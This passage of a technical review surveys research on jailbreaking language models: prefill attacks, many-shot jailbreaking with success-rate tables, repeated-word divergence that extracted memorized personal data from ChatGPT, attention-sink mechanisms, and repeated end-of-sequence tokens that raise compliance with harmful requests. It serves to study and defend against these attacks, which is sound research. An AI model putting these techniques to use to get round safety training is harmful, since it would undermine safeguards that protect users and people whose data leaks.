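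Zhan and colleagues' forged turns showed that control tokens still have some influence. Ye and colleagues tested text in user messages and tool output, whereas a prefill already has the right label, so it doesn't need the right style to pass as part of the answer. They also ran their classifier on only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

Struppek and colleagues' results cast doubt on the idea that a prefill works because it sounds like the model. Their plain agreements, which resemble a chat model's usual openings, worked far less often than openings that imitated a system message. The idea that the model mistakes the opening for its own words does not explain this difference. A broader form of role confusion could, because the model may treat text that sounds like a system message as having the authority of one.

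There is also evidence that chat models can distinguish their own text from another model's. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token. Chat models had lower entropy when reading their own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same questions, while base models showed no such gap. The gap was roughly zero in chat models of about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those of around 70 billion. If prefills worked mainly because models mistake them for their own writing, larger models should resist them better, but Struppek and colleagues generally did not find this.

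A model can also recognize that text was inserted into its output and still follow it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used trivial choices, such as independent or blockbuster games, instead of harmful requests, because a model might reject a harmful opening for its content alone. They kept only the choices that a model made consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text in favour of the other option and later asked the model whether any of its earlier output had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never raised a false alarm. When the insertion was the start of its reply, the model correctly identified it but still followed it in 28% of cases.

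Across eight models, detecting insertions and resisting them were almost uncorrelated (0.08). An unfamiliar style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected whether the model returned to its usual answer. Each model was asked about authorship only after it had continued the text, so a correct reply doesn't prove that it was using that information while it wrote. Still, these results suggest that confusion over who wrote the text can help an attack but isn't necessary for it.

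Models also seem to keep track of harm after they have started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserted parts of the response marker partway through an answer and read the model's activations there. As the text grew longer, activations at these tokens distinguished harmful from harmless answers more clearly, while those at the latest word of the answer gave a much weaker signal. The information needed for a refusal is apparently still present, but it is easiest to detect at the tokens where a model normally begins its answer.

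### Models that change later in the answer

Some recent training methods produce a different curve. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before answering. It reports that divergence from the base model stays high through the reasoning and the answer on safety data, but very low on general tasks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared its method with standard DPO on three models, and its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. What these curves show depends on the text used to measure them. High divergence partway through a harmful answer suggests that the model would resist continuing it, but high divergence in the model's own careful reasoning may show only that the base model doesn't reason that way.

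In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instructed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B to assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. They trained the models by rewarding correct decisions or safe replies, and compared them with untrained models given the same instructions. The differences between the trained and untrained models extended across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply, rather than being concentrated in the first words.

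Ma and colleagues argue that this removes the single weak point at the start of the answer, but their tests suggest that much of the weakness has moved to the decision. When they overwrote the decision with a refusal, the reply was safe every time, even before training, just as starting the answer with a refusal made Qi and colleagues' base models safe. Overwriting it with a decision to comply made replies less safe, although training reduced the damage. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can write the decision as easily as the first words of an ordinary answer.

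## Repeated question-and-answer examples in a long prompt

A language model becomes more likely to write a sentence each time that sentence appears in its context. Researchers call this self-reinforcement and first studied it as a defect that traps models in loops. An attacker can use a related tendency, without writing any of the model's answer, by filling a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then putting the real request at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tried this on Claude 2.0 in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). The model gave harmful answers to under 1% of requests after one exchange and to between 39% and 73%, depending on the subject, after 205. Researchers later found that harmless examples and even meaningless text can also weaken refusal, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the examples' content and how much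 from the prompt's length.

### How repetition raises a sentence's probability

Models that always pick the most probable next token often end up repeating one sentence indefinitely. People almost never write this way. To find out why models do, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, copied a sentence 100 times and fed the copies to a model of 750 million parameters, which they had trained on Wikipedia articles. For the nth copy of a sentence with L tokens, they averaged the probability that the model gave to each token:

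TPₙ = (1/L) × Σ P(token l of copy n | all earlier copies and the first l − 1 tokens of this copy)

They also counted how many tokens had become more probable than in the sentence's first appearance, and how many of those were now the model's first choice. The test used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. After a single appearance, more than 90% of tokens had become more probable. All three measures rose with further copies, then levelled off. They rose faster for ordinary sentences, which were more probable to begin with, than for random strings. As with the RADIAL score, a high average doesn't mean the model is likely to write the whole sentence.

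*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in two families of models with up to 65 billion parameters. In one example, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Even repeated strings of random tokens approached a probability of 1. Xu and colleagues had earlier seen a weaker effect for such strings, and Yan and colleagues suggest the effect was stronger in their study because the models were larger and trained on much more data.

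The repeated text doesn't have to be a whole sentence. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of each sentence and replaced the others with new random ones in every copy. When the two tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, regardless of the distance. Yan and colleagues think models learn this from ordinary text, because the more often a word has already appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, the more likely it is to appear again.

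Repeated formatting matters for attacks because the examples in a long prompt usually differ in content but share a format. In a test with multiple-choice questions, Yan and colleagues found that a 65-billion-parameter model was still as likely to answer with one of the four letters when they hid the content of the example questions and options. That likelihood fell sharply when they replaced the option letters or the word "Answer:" in the examples. The model had apparently learned the form of the answer from the repeated parts alone.

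### Induction heads and repetition neurons

Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which set their attention weights separately. An induction head continues a pattern by copying. Suppose a text contains "red fox" and later "red" again. A head in an earlier layer has already added information to "fox" about the token before it. At the second "red", the induction head uses this information to attend to "fox" and makes it more probable as the next word. Every further copy of "red fox" gives the head another match with the same continuation.

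Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked instead at neurons, the individual units in the part of each layer that follows attention. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four small models and compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before and the 30 tokens after the loop began. A small number of neurons became much more active, and the strongest of these grew more active as the loop went on. Switching off such neurons when a loop began reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Boosting them produced loops in texts that had none, but boosting random neurons did so fairly often too, which makes this test less convincing. Hiraoka and Inui also compared the layers with many repetition neurons to those containing induction heads in three models, and in two of them the layers did not closely match.

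Loops that look identical can also arise in different ways. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, got models to write the same repeated text from two kinds of prompt. One was the start of an ordinary passage, from which the model fell into a loop by itself. The other already contained the repeated text twice. The model's confidence was high from the first repetition with the ordinary prompt, but started low with the repeated prompt and rose over the next few repetitions. Some attention heads contributed to the loop in both cases and others in only one. With the repeated prompt, a few heads also counteracted the loop, more strongly with each cycle.

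In an attack, the prompt supplies the repeated text. Hiraoka and Inui found their neurons in loops that the models had started themselves, so the same neurons may be less important in an attack. None of these experiments measured refusal. They show how repeated text makes its own continuation more likely, which is at most part of the reason a model complies with a harmful request.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

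In early 2023, a typical model could process about 4,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a long essay. By the following year, some could process a million or more, enough for hundreds of examples. Anil and colleagues had a model with no safety training write harmful questions and compliant answers. They shuffled these, formatted them as a conversation, added the target question and sent everything as a single query. In this basic form, the attack needs API access, because ordinary chat services don't let users insert an invented conversation history. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a public summary of the work, adds that the company briefed other developers before publishing.

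The table shows the share of requests for which Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer. A classifier built on Claude 2.0 judged the answers and agreed with human labels about 98% of the time.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
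| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The rates were still rising at 205 examples, which took up nearly 70,000 tokens. Anil and colleagues also used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. With enough examples in the prompt, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the harmful answer almost every time. Part of the team then repeated the attack with separate code on a public set of 200 harmful requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31% of them, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack tested on Claude 2.0.

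An attacker may not have examples on the subject of their request. When the target requests concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone didn't work, but a mixture of every subject except deception worked about as well as matching examples. In most other categories, leaving out the target subject reduced success, though more examples still helped. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues found that examples from more categories of harm worked better on GPT-5.4, which also suggests that variety helps.

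### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured how probable a harmful answer became as they added examples. They found that it followed a power law:

−(average of ln P(harmful answer | n examples)) = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the answer's negative log-probability, which falls towards zero as the answer becomes more likely. C sets its starting level, α sets how quickly it falls as the number of examples n grows, and K is the level it approaches in a very long prompt.

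In a harmless case with invented numbers, a developer has trained an assistant to reply only in English, and a user adds examples in which it replies in French. For one short French reply, let C be 8, α be 0.5 and K be 0.

| Examples | Negative log-probability | Probability of the French reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

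Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the negative log-probability. The reply still looks very unlikely after four examples, but the trend is already clear on the logarithmic scale. If K were 1 instead of 0, the probability could never rise above 37%, however long the prompt.

The law also gives a way to judge safety training. In the experiments, ordinary safety training raised C but did not reduce α. The same was true when Anil and colleagues trained models specifically to give harmless answers after up to ten harmful examples. In the French case, doubling C would increase the number of examples needed for a probability of 37% from 64 to 256, while halving α instead would increase it to 4,096. Training that only raises C therefore means the attack needs more examples, but a long enough prompt can still succeed, much as Wolf and colleagues' mixture theorem predicts.

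However, the law describes the probability of specific answers the researchers had already written, but an attack succeeds if the model gives any harmful answer. For a full-length answer, the negative log-probability was in the hundreds, so the model would practically never write those exact words. Part of the fall in negative log-probability could be due to the model learning the style and format of the examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Yet in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, the attack success rate for that model stayed close to zero at most prompt lengths while the negative log-probability fell steadily.

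### Why examples might follow such a law

Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, followed similar power laws in the base model behind Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If so, the attack would be hard to block without damaging a useful ability. In-context learning could also explain why larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples.

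They offer a simplified model of how the law could arise. In it, one attention head gives equal weight to all n examples and passes on the average of what it reads from them. If the examples are a random sample, the variance of that average shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and as a result so does the gap between the expected probability of a harmful answer and its limit. The same result can also come from the first token of the sequence, which acts as an attention sink and loses weight to the examples as their number grows.

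The two routes differ in how exact copies of an example would affect the model, though Anil and colleagues didn't test this. Under the first route, extra copies would do nothing, because the average of identical examples is the same as a single example. Under the second, they would still help by drawing weight away from the first token. The simplified model always gives an exponent of 1, whereas the exponents measured in the Claude 2.0 family increased with model size.

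*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that harmful examples also move the model's representation of the request away from the region associated with refusal, and that this movement depends on the number of examples. Adding one safe example at the end of the prompt counteracted much of the effect.

The position of defensive text may matter more than its amount. Anil and colleagues put 20 examples of refusals before an attack with 205 harmful examples, and the attack's success rate only fell from 61% to 54%. Warnings placed both before and after the attack cut the rate to 2%. The warnings also differed from the refusals in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, but it fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that models tend to follow the most recent text.

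### Varied examples, repeated examples and filler

If the attack works by teaching the model to comply, harmful examples should work better than harmless ones, and filler shouldn't work at all. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* tested this on Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The prompts contained varied harmful examples, varied harmless ones, an equal mixture of the two, copies of a single example, essays, or meaningless Latin-like text. Each prompt ended with one of 50 harmful requests that the models normally refused.

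Most of these prompts also opened with an instruction to play a role without restrictions. In runs with an ordinary instruction to be helpful, harmful examples had little effect until the prompt was near its maximum length. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 4% of requests after 256 examples and 78% after 512. Qwen2.5-7B went from 10% to 92%, while Llama 3.1 8B never complied. These sudden jumps look more like a failure to handle very long text than the gradual learning in Anil and colleagues' results.

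With the role instruction, the results for Llama 3.1 70B were much less regular:

| Examples after the role instruction | All harmful | Half harmful | All harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 47% | 32% | 83% |
| 8 | 4% | 29% | 90% |
| 32 | 2% | 2% | 45% |
| 128 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 512 | 85% | 68% | 33% |

In the first rows of the table, a single harmless example raised compliance from 3% to 83% while adding only a few hundred tokens. This doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that vulnerability depends mainly on the length of the prompt and very little on what the examples contain. The example probably made the role instruction more effective, perhaps because it showed an assistant that answers questions and gave the model nothing to refuse.

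Content also mattered at full length, where harmful examples worked more than twice as well as harmless ones. The best evidence that length has an effect is that the success rate with harmless examples rose from 0% at 256 to 33% at 512, although none of those examples showed the model how to answer a harmful request.

Another comparison varied the length of the examples. With prompts of about 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 88% of requests after 128 long harmful examples, 85% after 512 medium ones and 80% after 2,048 short ones. At this size, total prompt length mattered more than the number of examples. At around 8,000 tokens, however, the rates were 6% with long examples, 2% with medium ones and 68% with short ones, so prompts of the same length could have very different effects.

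Safety training may explain why harmful examples worked so poorly in the middle of the range. Meta has reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such training, was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, while the chat version was more vulnerable to harmless ones. The training may have taught the model to treat a run of harmful answers as a warning sign, which would not protect it against a run of harmless ones.

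On the Llama models, copies of one example generally worked better than varied harmful examples, whether or not the copied example was harmful. Meaningless text worked about as well as the varied examples or better. Self-reinforcement could explain some of the effect of copies, since repeating an exchange strengthens the pattern of a question followed by an answer, but it can't easily explain the effect of meaningless prose, which lacks that pattern. The role instruction already encouraged the model to comply, however, so these runs don't show that filler alone can overcome refusal.

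Repeating a single example had the opposite effect on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers tested with its safety filters off, so the effect seen in the Llama models doesn't hold for language models in general. Gemini's compliance fell from 14% to 1% after 512 copies of a harmful example and from 13% to 3% after 512 copies of a harmless one. In contrast, 512 varied harmful examples raised compliance to 31%.

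The results also differ from Anil and colleagues' in that examples on a single subject did about as well as a mixture. The researchers suggest this could be because they took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had new ones written. Examples may have less influence on a model that was trained on them. The judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to decide mainly by whether the model accepted the request, so some of the successes near the maximum length could be answers in which the model agreed to help but said little of use.

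### Sending the whole prompt twice

A simpler test of repetition is to send the same prompt twice in one message. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did this as a control in their study of harmful requests disguised as mathematics, *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*. They made 56 comparisons across four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, duplication lowered the attack success rate by 0.46 percentage points, and in 86% of the comparisons the rate changed by at most five points.

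Only eight of the comparisons used undisguised requests. The rate rose in four of these, fell in three and stayed the same in one, with an average drop of again about half a point. The largest increase across all comparisons was 13 points, on Llama 3 8B, for requests with mathematical symbols scattered through them. The rate for the same model and disguise also rose by nine points on the second set of requests, so duplication may occasionally help.

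The small average effect is expected under self-reinforcement, because a duplicated request makes the model more likely to write the request again, but the prompt contains no compliant answer for it to continue. The test adds only one copy to a fairly short prompt, so it can't rule out an effect from hundreds of copies.

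## One word repeated hundreds of times

A language model can stop repeating a word after a very long run, despite self-reinforcement, in which each copy makes the next more likely. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It wrote the word several hundred times, then drifted into unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. Later work on open-weight models linked this kind of failure to attention sinks. Inside the model, tokens in a long run of repeats come to resemble the first token of a new text.

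### Getting ChatGPT to copy its training data

Language models memorize some of their training text, and Nasr and colleagues wanted to know how much of it an outsider could recover. They prompted base models with five random tokens from Wikipedia, let them continue, and checked how much of the output exactly copied existing text. Copied passages made up between 0.03% and 1.4% of the tokens from the open models they tested, but only 0.02% of 50 million tokens from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The figure was at least 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation.

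ChatGPT might have memorized very little, or its chat training might have hidden what it had memorized. The chat template alone makes copying less likely, because the model replies to the attacker's text instead of continuing it. Asking the model to repeat a word got around this. It repeated the word correctly at first, then stopped and wrote other text, which Nasr and colleagues call divergence. Most of that text was nonsense, but roughly 3% of tokens were copied from training data, about 150 times the rate in ordinary use.

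The attack recovered more than 10,000 different memorized passages with $200 worth of queries. A revised version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), raised the count to 27,171. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters. Others contained poems, computer code and people's contact details. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% included memorized personal information, counting names, birthdays, social media accounts and addresses. In the later count, phone numbers and email addresses alone appeared in 9.5% of the outputs.

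Chat training had hidden this material well. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from the chat model and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while the Instruct model completed 75%. An auditor who tested the chat model this way would have concluded that it had memorized almost nothing.

Only words that the tokenizer encodes as a single token made ChatGPT diverge, and the most productive of these yielded over 100 times as much memorized text as the least productive. The Instruct model, whose probabilities OpenAI made available, showed the same pattern. After a few hundred copies of a one-token word, the probability of another copy fell from 90% to below 0.1%, but with words of two or three tokens it stayed above 99% even after several thousand copies. Nasr and colleagues could not explain the difference.

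### Checking for copies and informing OpenAI

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers built a nine-terabyte substitute from four public collections of web text. They counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text in this substitute. They chose that length by checking news articles written after the collections were made. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap with the collections was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this to be safe. They also discarded matches with little variety, such as lists of numbers.

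The method misses anything that ChatGPT learned from text outside the four collections. To estimate how much, the researchers manually searched the web for passages from 494 outputs. They found matches for 150, while the automatic method had found matches for only 70. Some of the gap exists because the manual search accepted near-exact copies. A match on the web doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on that page, but thousands of exact copies this long are unlikely to be coincidental.

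Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30 and allowed 90 days for a fix before publishing. Other people had noticed the strange outputs by early August without realizing that they contained training data.

### Derailment, leakage and refusal

ChatGPT was unusually prone to leaking memorized text. All 12 open models in the revised study diverged, some of them often, but Nasr and colleagues give rates of memorized text for three of them, all below 0.14% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35% of the tokens it then wrote came from memorized passages. The attack did not work on GPT-4, but this doesn't mean GPT-4 had memorized less. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 of the passages recovered from ChatGPT, 11% of the tokens it wrote belonged to other memorized passages, up from 0.6%.

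The attack on ChatGPT no longer works, but models still diverge. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives divergence rates of about 69% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash models and 59% for the Gemini 2.5 family. Models that did not diverge often refused to repeat the word or misunderstood the request. Google also reports that these models memorize much less than earlier ones and that it found no personal information in their memorized output. Divergence therefore seems to have remained common while leakage became rarer, although the two sets of Gemini tests may have differed in their details.

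Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, studied why a model that stops repeating a token sometimes produces memorized text and sometimes meaningless text. They gave Llama 2 70B 500 prompts that asked it to repeat a token, and it stopped repeating in 78% of cases. Before it produced memorized text, its uncertainty about the next token rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens. Any rise before meaningless text was smaller or shorter. Ko and colleagues consider such a spike necessary for a leak but not sufficient. They then searched for prompts that keep the model uncertain without asking for repetition, and recovered memorized text from the same model in up to 22.2% of attempts. Repetition may therefore cause leaks mainly by making the model uncertain about what comes next, an effect that other inputs can also produce.

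None of these experiments involved a harmful request, since repeating a word is harmless. Researchers measured success by whether the output matched existing text, not by a judge's verdict on the answer. An automated tool rated 133 of ChatGPT's diverged outputs as probably toxic, but nobody had requested that content, and the attacker could not choose its subject.

Nasr and colleagues describe their attack as undoing the model's alignment, which is accurate in the sense that ChatGPT stopped behaving like a chat assistant. This does not establish that the model also stops refusing harmful requests, because a long repetition placed next to such a request could equally leave the refusal intact or produce unrelated text. Showing that repetition leads to compliance requires an experiment that includes a harmful request and measures how often the model answers it.

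### How a model marks its first token

The first explanation of divergence drew on how developers prepare training data. They join many documents into one long sequence, with a control token between them, so the model learns to disregard earlier text whenever that token appears. Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long repetition has a similar effect. In LLaMA 7B, they compared an internal vector at each repeated token with the corresponding vector at the control token that starts a text. The directions of the two vectors grew more similar as the repetitions continued, which did not happen in ordinary text. The comparison did not establish what caused this resemblance.

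Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, identified the mechanism that creates attention sinks as a likely cause. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, the first token often receives more attention than any other in 98% of the attention heads of widely used models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how researchers discovered sinks while trying to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. The model's predictions became much worse once the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of them restored its performance. One interpretation is that the first token gives a head somewhere to put its attention when no other token is relevant.

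Yona and colleagues describe how Llama 2 7B produces a sink:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Its heads prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it has to put all its attention on itself, and its output from this layer differs clearly from that of later tokens. A single neuron can separate the two groups perfectly.
2. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to the first token's activation.
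3. Attention heads in later layers give this enlarged activation a very high weight.

The first step detects that attention has brought in only the token's own information, rather than checking the token's position directly. A long run of identical tokens can produce the same result, because averaging identical contributions gives the same value as one of them alone. The neurons then enlarge the activations of the repeated tokens too, and later layers attend to those tokens as they would to a real first token. On this account, the extra attention sinks disrupt the model's processing until it stops following the task.

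Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the first step on five models by forcing the 16th token of ordinary passages to attend only to itself. The share of attention heads in which that token received an average weight above 0.3 rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2 7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Changing the first token's encoded position had little effect in most of the models, which supports the idea that self-attention matters more than position.

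### The convergence theorem

Yona and colleagues prove that as the number of consecutive copies of a token grows, the model's activation at the last copy approaches the activation it would compute for that token with nothing before it. This holds even when a fixed sequence of other tokens, such as an instruction, precedes the copies.

The proof starts with a single layer. Each token j has a value vector vⱼ, which holds the information that attention passes on from it, and attention produces a weighted average of these vectors. For x by itself, the average is simply v, the value vector of x. In the long text, every copy also contributes v, because common methods of encoding position change the attention weights but not the value vectors. Only the k fixed tokens can cause a difference:

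difference = Σ αⱼ (vⱼ − v), summed over the k fixed tokens

Here αⱼ is the weight on token j. Attention scores have a limited range, so no single token can hold on to a large share of the weight as the text grows, and each αⱼ is at most e^δ/n for some constant δ. If no value vector is longer than r, the difference is at most

2 × r × k × e^δ / n

which shrinks towards zero as n increases. The rest of the network can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor, and Yona and colleagues use this to extend the result to any number of layers.

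In a hypothetical example where the instruction has four tokens and attention is spread equally, the instruction gets 10% of the attention after 36 copies of the word and 1% after 396. The heads in Llama 2's first layer give more weight to tokens other than the current one, so the instruction would keep more than an equal share for longer, but additional copies would eventually dilute that share too.

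This result helps explain why self-reinforcement can stop. If the activation at the last copy matches that of a lone word, the model should predict whatever usually follows that word at the start of a text, which is rarely the same word again. A model with one word of context also has little information to predict from, which fits the high uncertainty that Ko and colleagues observed before leaks. The result would also explain the difference between short and long words. When a word has two tokens, attention averages two different value vectors, and the average matches neither token alone.

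The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give the number of copies needed to get close to it, and a real model's context window may be too short to hold that many. In Llama 2, the output of the first attention layer clearly approached that of a single token within a few hundred copies. But the number of copies needed to create a sink differed almost ninefold across the four models that Yona and colleagues examined, and some words did not create one in Llama 2 at all. Their detailed account of the first attention layer applies only to Llama 2.

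Other models show the same general pattern with varying strength. When Kiya and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B sequences of 64 identical tokens, very large activations appeared at every position. A single different token near the start made the effect subside afterwards. This fits the theorem, since 64 tokens may be too few to dilute one different token. Results were similar in two of the other models but weaker and less consistent in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that with repeated tokens, every position also resembled a sink in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM.

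### Switching off and repairing the sink neurons

Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they added to the first token's activation, then set the output of the top-ranked ones to zero. In Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, zeroing one or two neurons greatly reduced the size of the activations at both the first token and the repeated words. This is good evidence that the same neurons enlarge both. It does not by itself show that the enlarged activations make the model stop repeating, because the experiment did not measure the text that followed.

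Switching these neurons off permanently would also remove the real sink, which the model needs to write fluently. The repair therefore does not change activity at the first token. It records how active the sink neuron is at the second token, where activity is normally low, and holds the neuron at that level for the rest of the text. The table shows how the repair changed scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, in percentage points.

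| Test | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for Llama 2, but Mistral did slightly worse on all five tests, so the repair may slightly reduce its performance. The evidence that the repair prevents divergence is weaker, because they give examples of repaired output but don't measure how often the model still diverges.

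They also do not explain how extra sinks lead to memorized text. Their example of a leak comes from Pythia 12B, whose training data is public. When prompted with one repeated word, the model wrote a description of 3D printing that closely paraphrased a page in that data. Nasr and colleagues counted text as memorized only if 50 tokens matched the training data exactly, so this description would not have counted.

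Exact repetition isn't required to trigger the mechanism, so a filter that looks only for repeated words does not remove the weakness.

Some newer models use gated attention, in which a head can reduce its own output to nothing and so no longer needs a token on which to put unused attention. Others have a built-in sink, a learned parameter that absorbs some of the attention. The theorem's proof doesn't carry over directly to models with a built-in sink, because the sink takes a share of the attention when a token is alone but almost none when there are thousands of copies. Neither design necessarily prevents tokens from acting as sinks. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token can still attract substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a built-in sink, and similar sinks may form in models with gates.

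### Detecting runaway repetition

ChatGPT leaked text when it stopped repeating. Models can also get stuck repeating, and attackers exploit this to waste a provider's computing power. In *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of such loops inside the model. Hiraoka and Inui's repetition neurons become active once a loop has started, and earlier studies had found such signals mainly in middle and late layers.

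Their method examines what each layer adds to the activation as the model writes. If the output repeats a six-token phrase, for example, they compare additions six tokens apart and average the absolute differences. They divide this average by the corresponding one for normal outputs. They then choose a layer where the ratio is low and changes little over the next few layers, and weaken selected components of the activation there.

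In all three models that the researchers compared in detail, the method selected one of the first four layers during attacks and layers 9 to 18 for normal outputs. Legitimate requests for repetition produced a pattern much like that of ordinary requests, so the signal seems to reflect a loss of control and not just repeated words. It appears at about the same depth as the sink neurons that Yona and colleagues found, but nobody has shown that the two are connected.

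On average, the intervention reduced the share of outputs that fell into a loop by 57%. The next table compares the intervention with a much simpler rule, which forbids the model from writing any short sequence of tokens twice, on three models that read both images and text.

| Model and attack | No defence | No-repeat rule | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B, altered image | 92% | 4% | 16% |
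| InstructBLIP 7B, optimized text | 96% | 4% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, altered image | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, optimized text | 100% | 4% | 60% |
| LLaVA 7B, altered image | 88% | 0% | 8% |
| LLaVA 7B, optimized text | 76% | 0% | 0% |

The simple rule did at least as well in every row. It also barely lowered accuracy on two sets of ordinary questions about images, where the average was 80.5% without a defence, 80.25% with the rule and 80.0% with the new method. Those questions mostly need short answers, though. A ban on repeated sequences could do more damage in code, tables or legal text, where repetition is normal, and a method based on internal signals could be more useful there.

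The method also worked on text-only models. Across five of them, including the reasoning models Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash, accuracy on general knowledge questions changed by at most two points. But once the researchers have calibrated the method on examples of attacks, it makes the same adjustment to every request instead of flagging suspicious ones, so an attack unlike those examples might get past it.

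In a final experiment, researchers replaced the selected components' values in looping runs with those from matching normal runs. This stopped the loop in 80% of cases, compared with 40% when they replaced the values of the same number of randomly chosen components. Adding the attack's values to normal runs made the output break down but not loop. The early signal therefore contributes to runaway repetition but cannot produce it alone.

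## Repeated control tokens just before the response marker

Repeating an ordinary word can disrupt a model's output, but the experiments that showed this didn't include requests the model should refuse. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) added repeated end-of-sequence tokens after harmful requests. This control token normally marks the end of a finished text and contains no instruction. All 12 open-weight models they tested answered more of the requests when the tokens were added, though the increase was modest for most models.

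### Success rates with the added tokens

Yu and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set. They put the extra tokens at the end of the user's message, so only the template's closing tokens and the response marker separated these tokens from the answer. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained no typical refusal phrase and GPT-3.5 classified it as harmful.

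| Model | Request alone | With end-of-sequence tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 0% | 71% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 1% | 69% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 0% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20% | 28% |
| MPT 7B Chat | 5% | 16% |
| Gemma 2B | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 0% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 9% |
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 8% |
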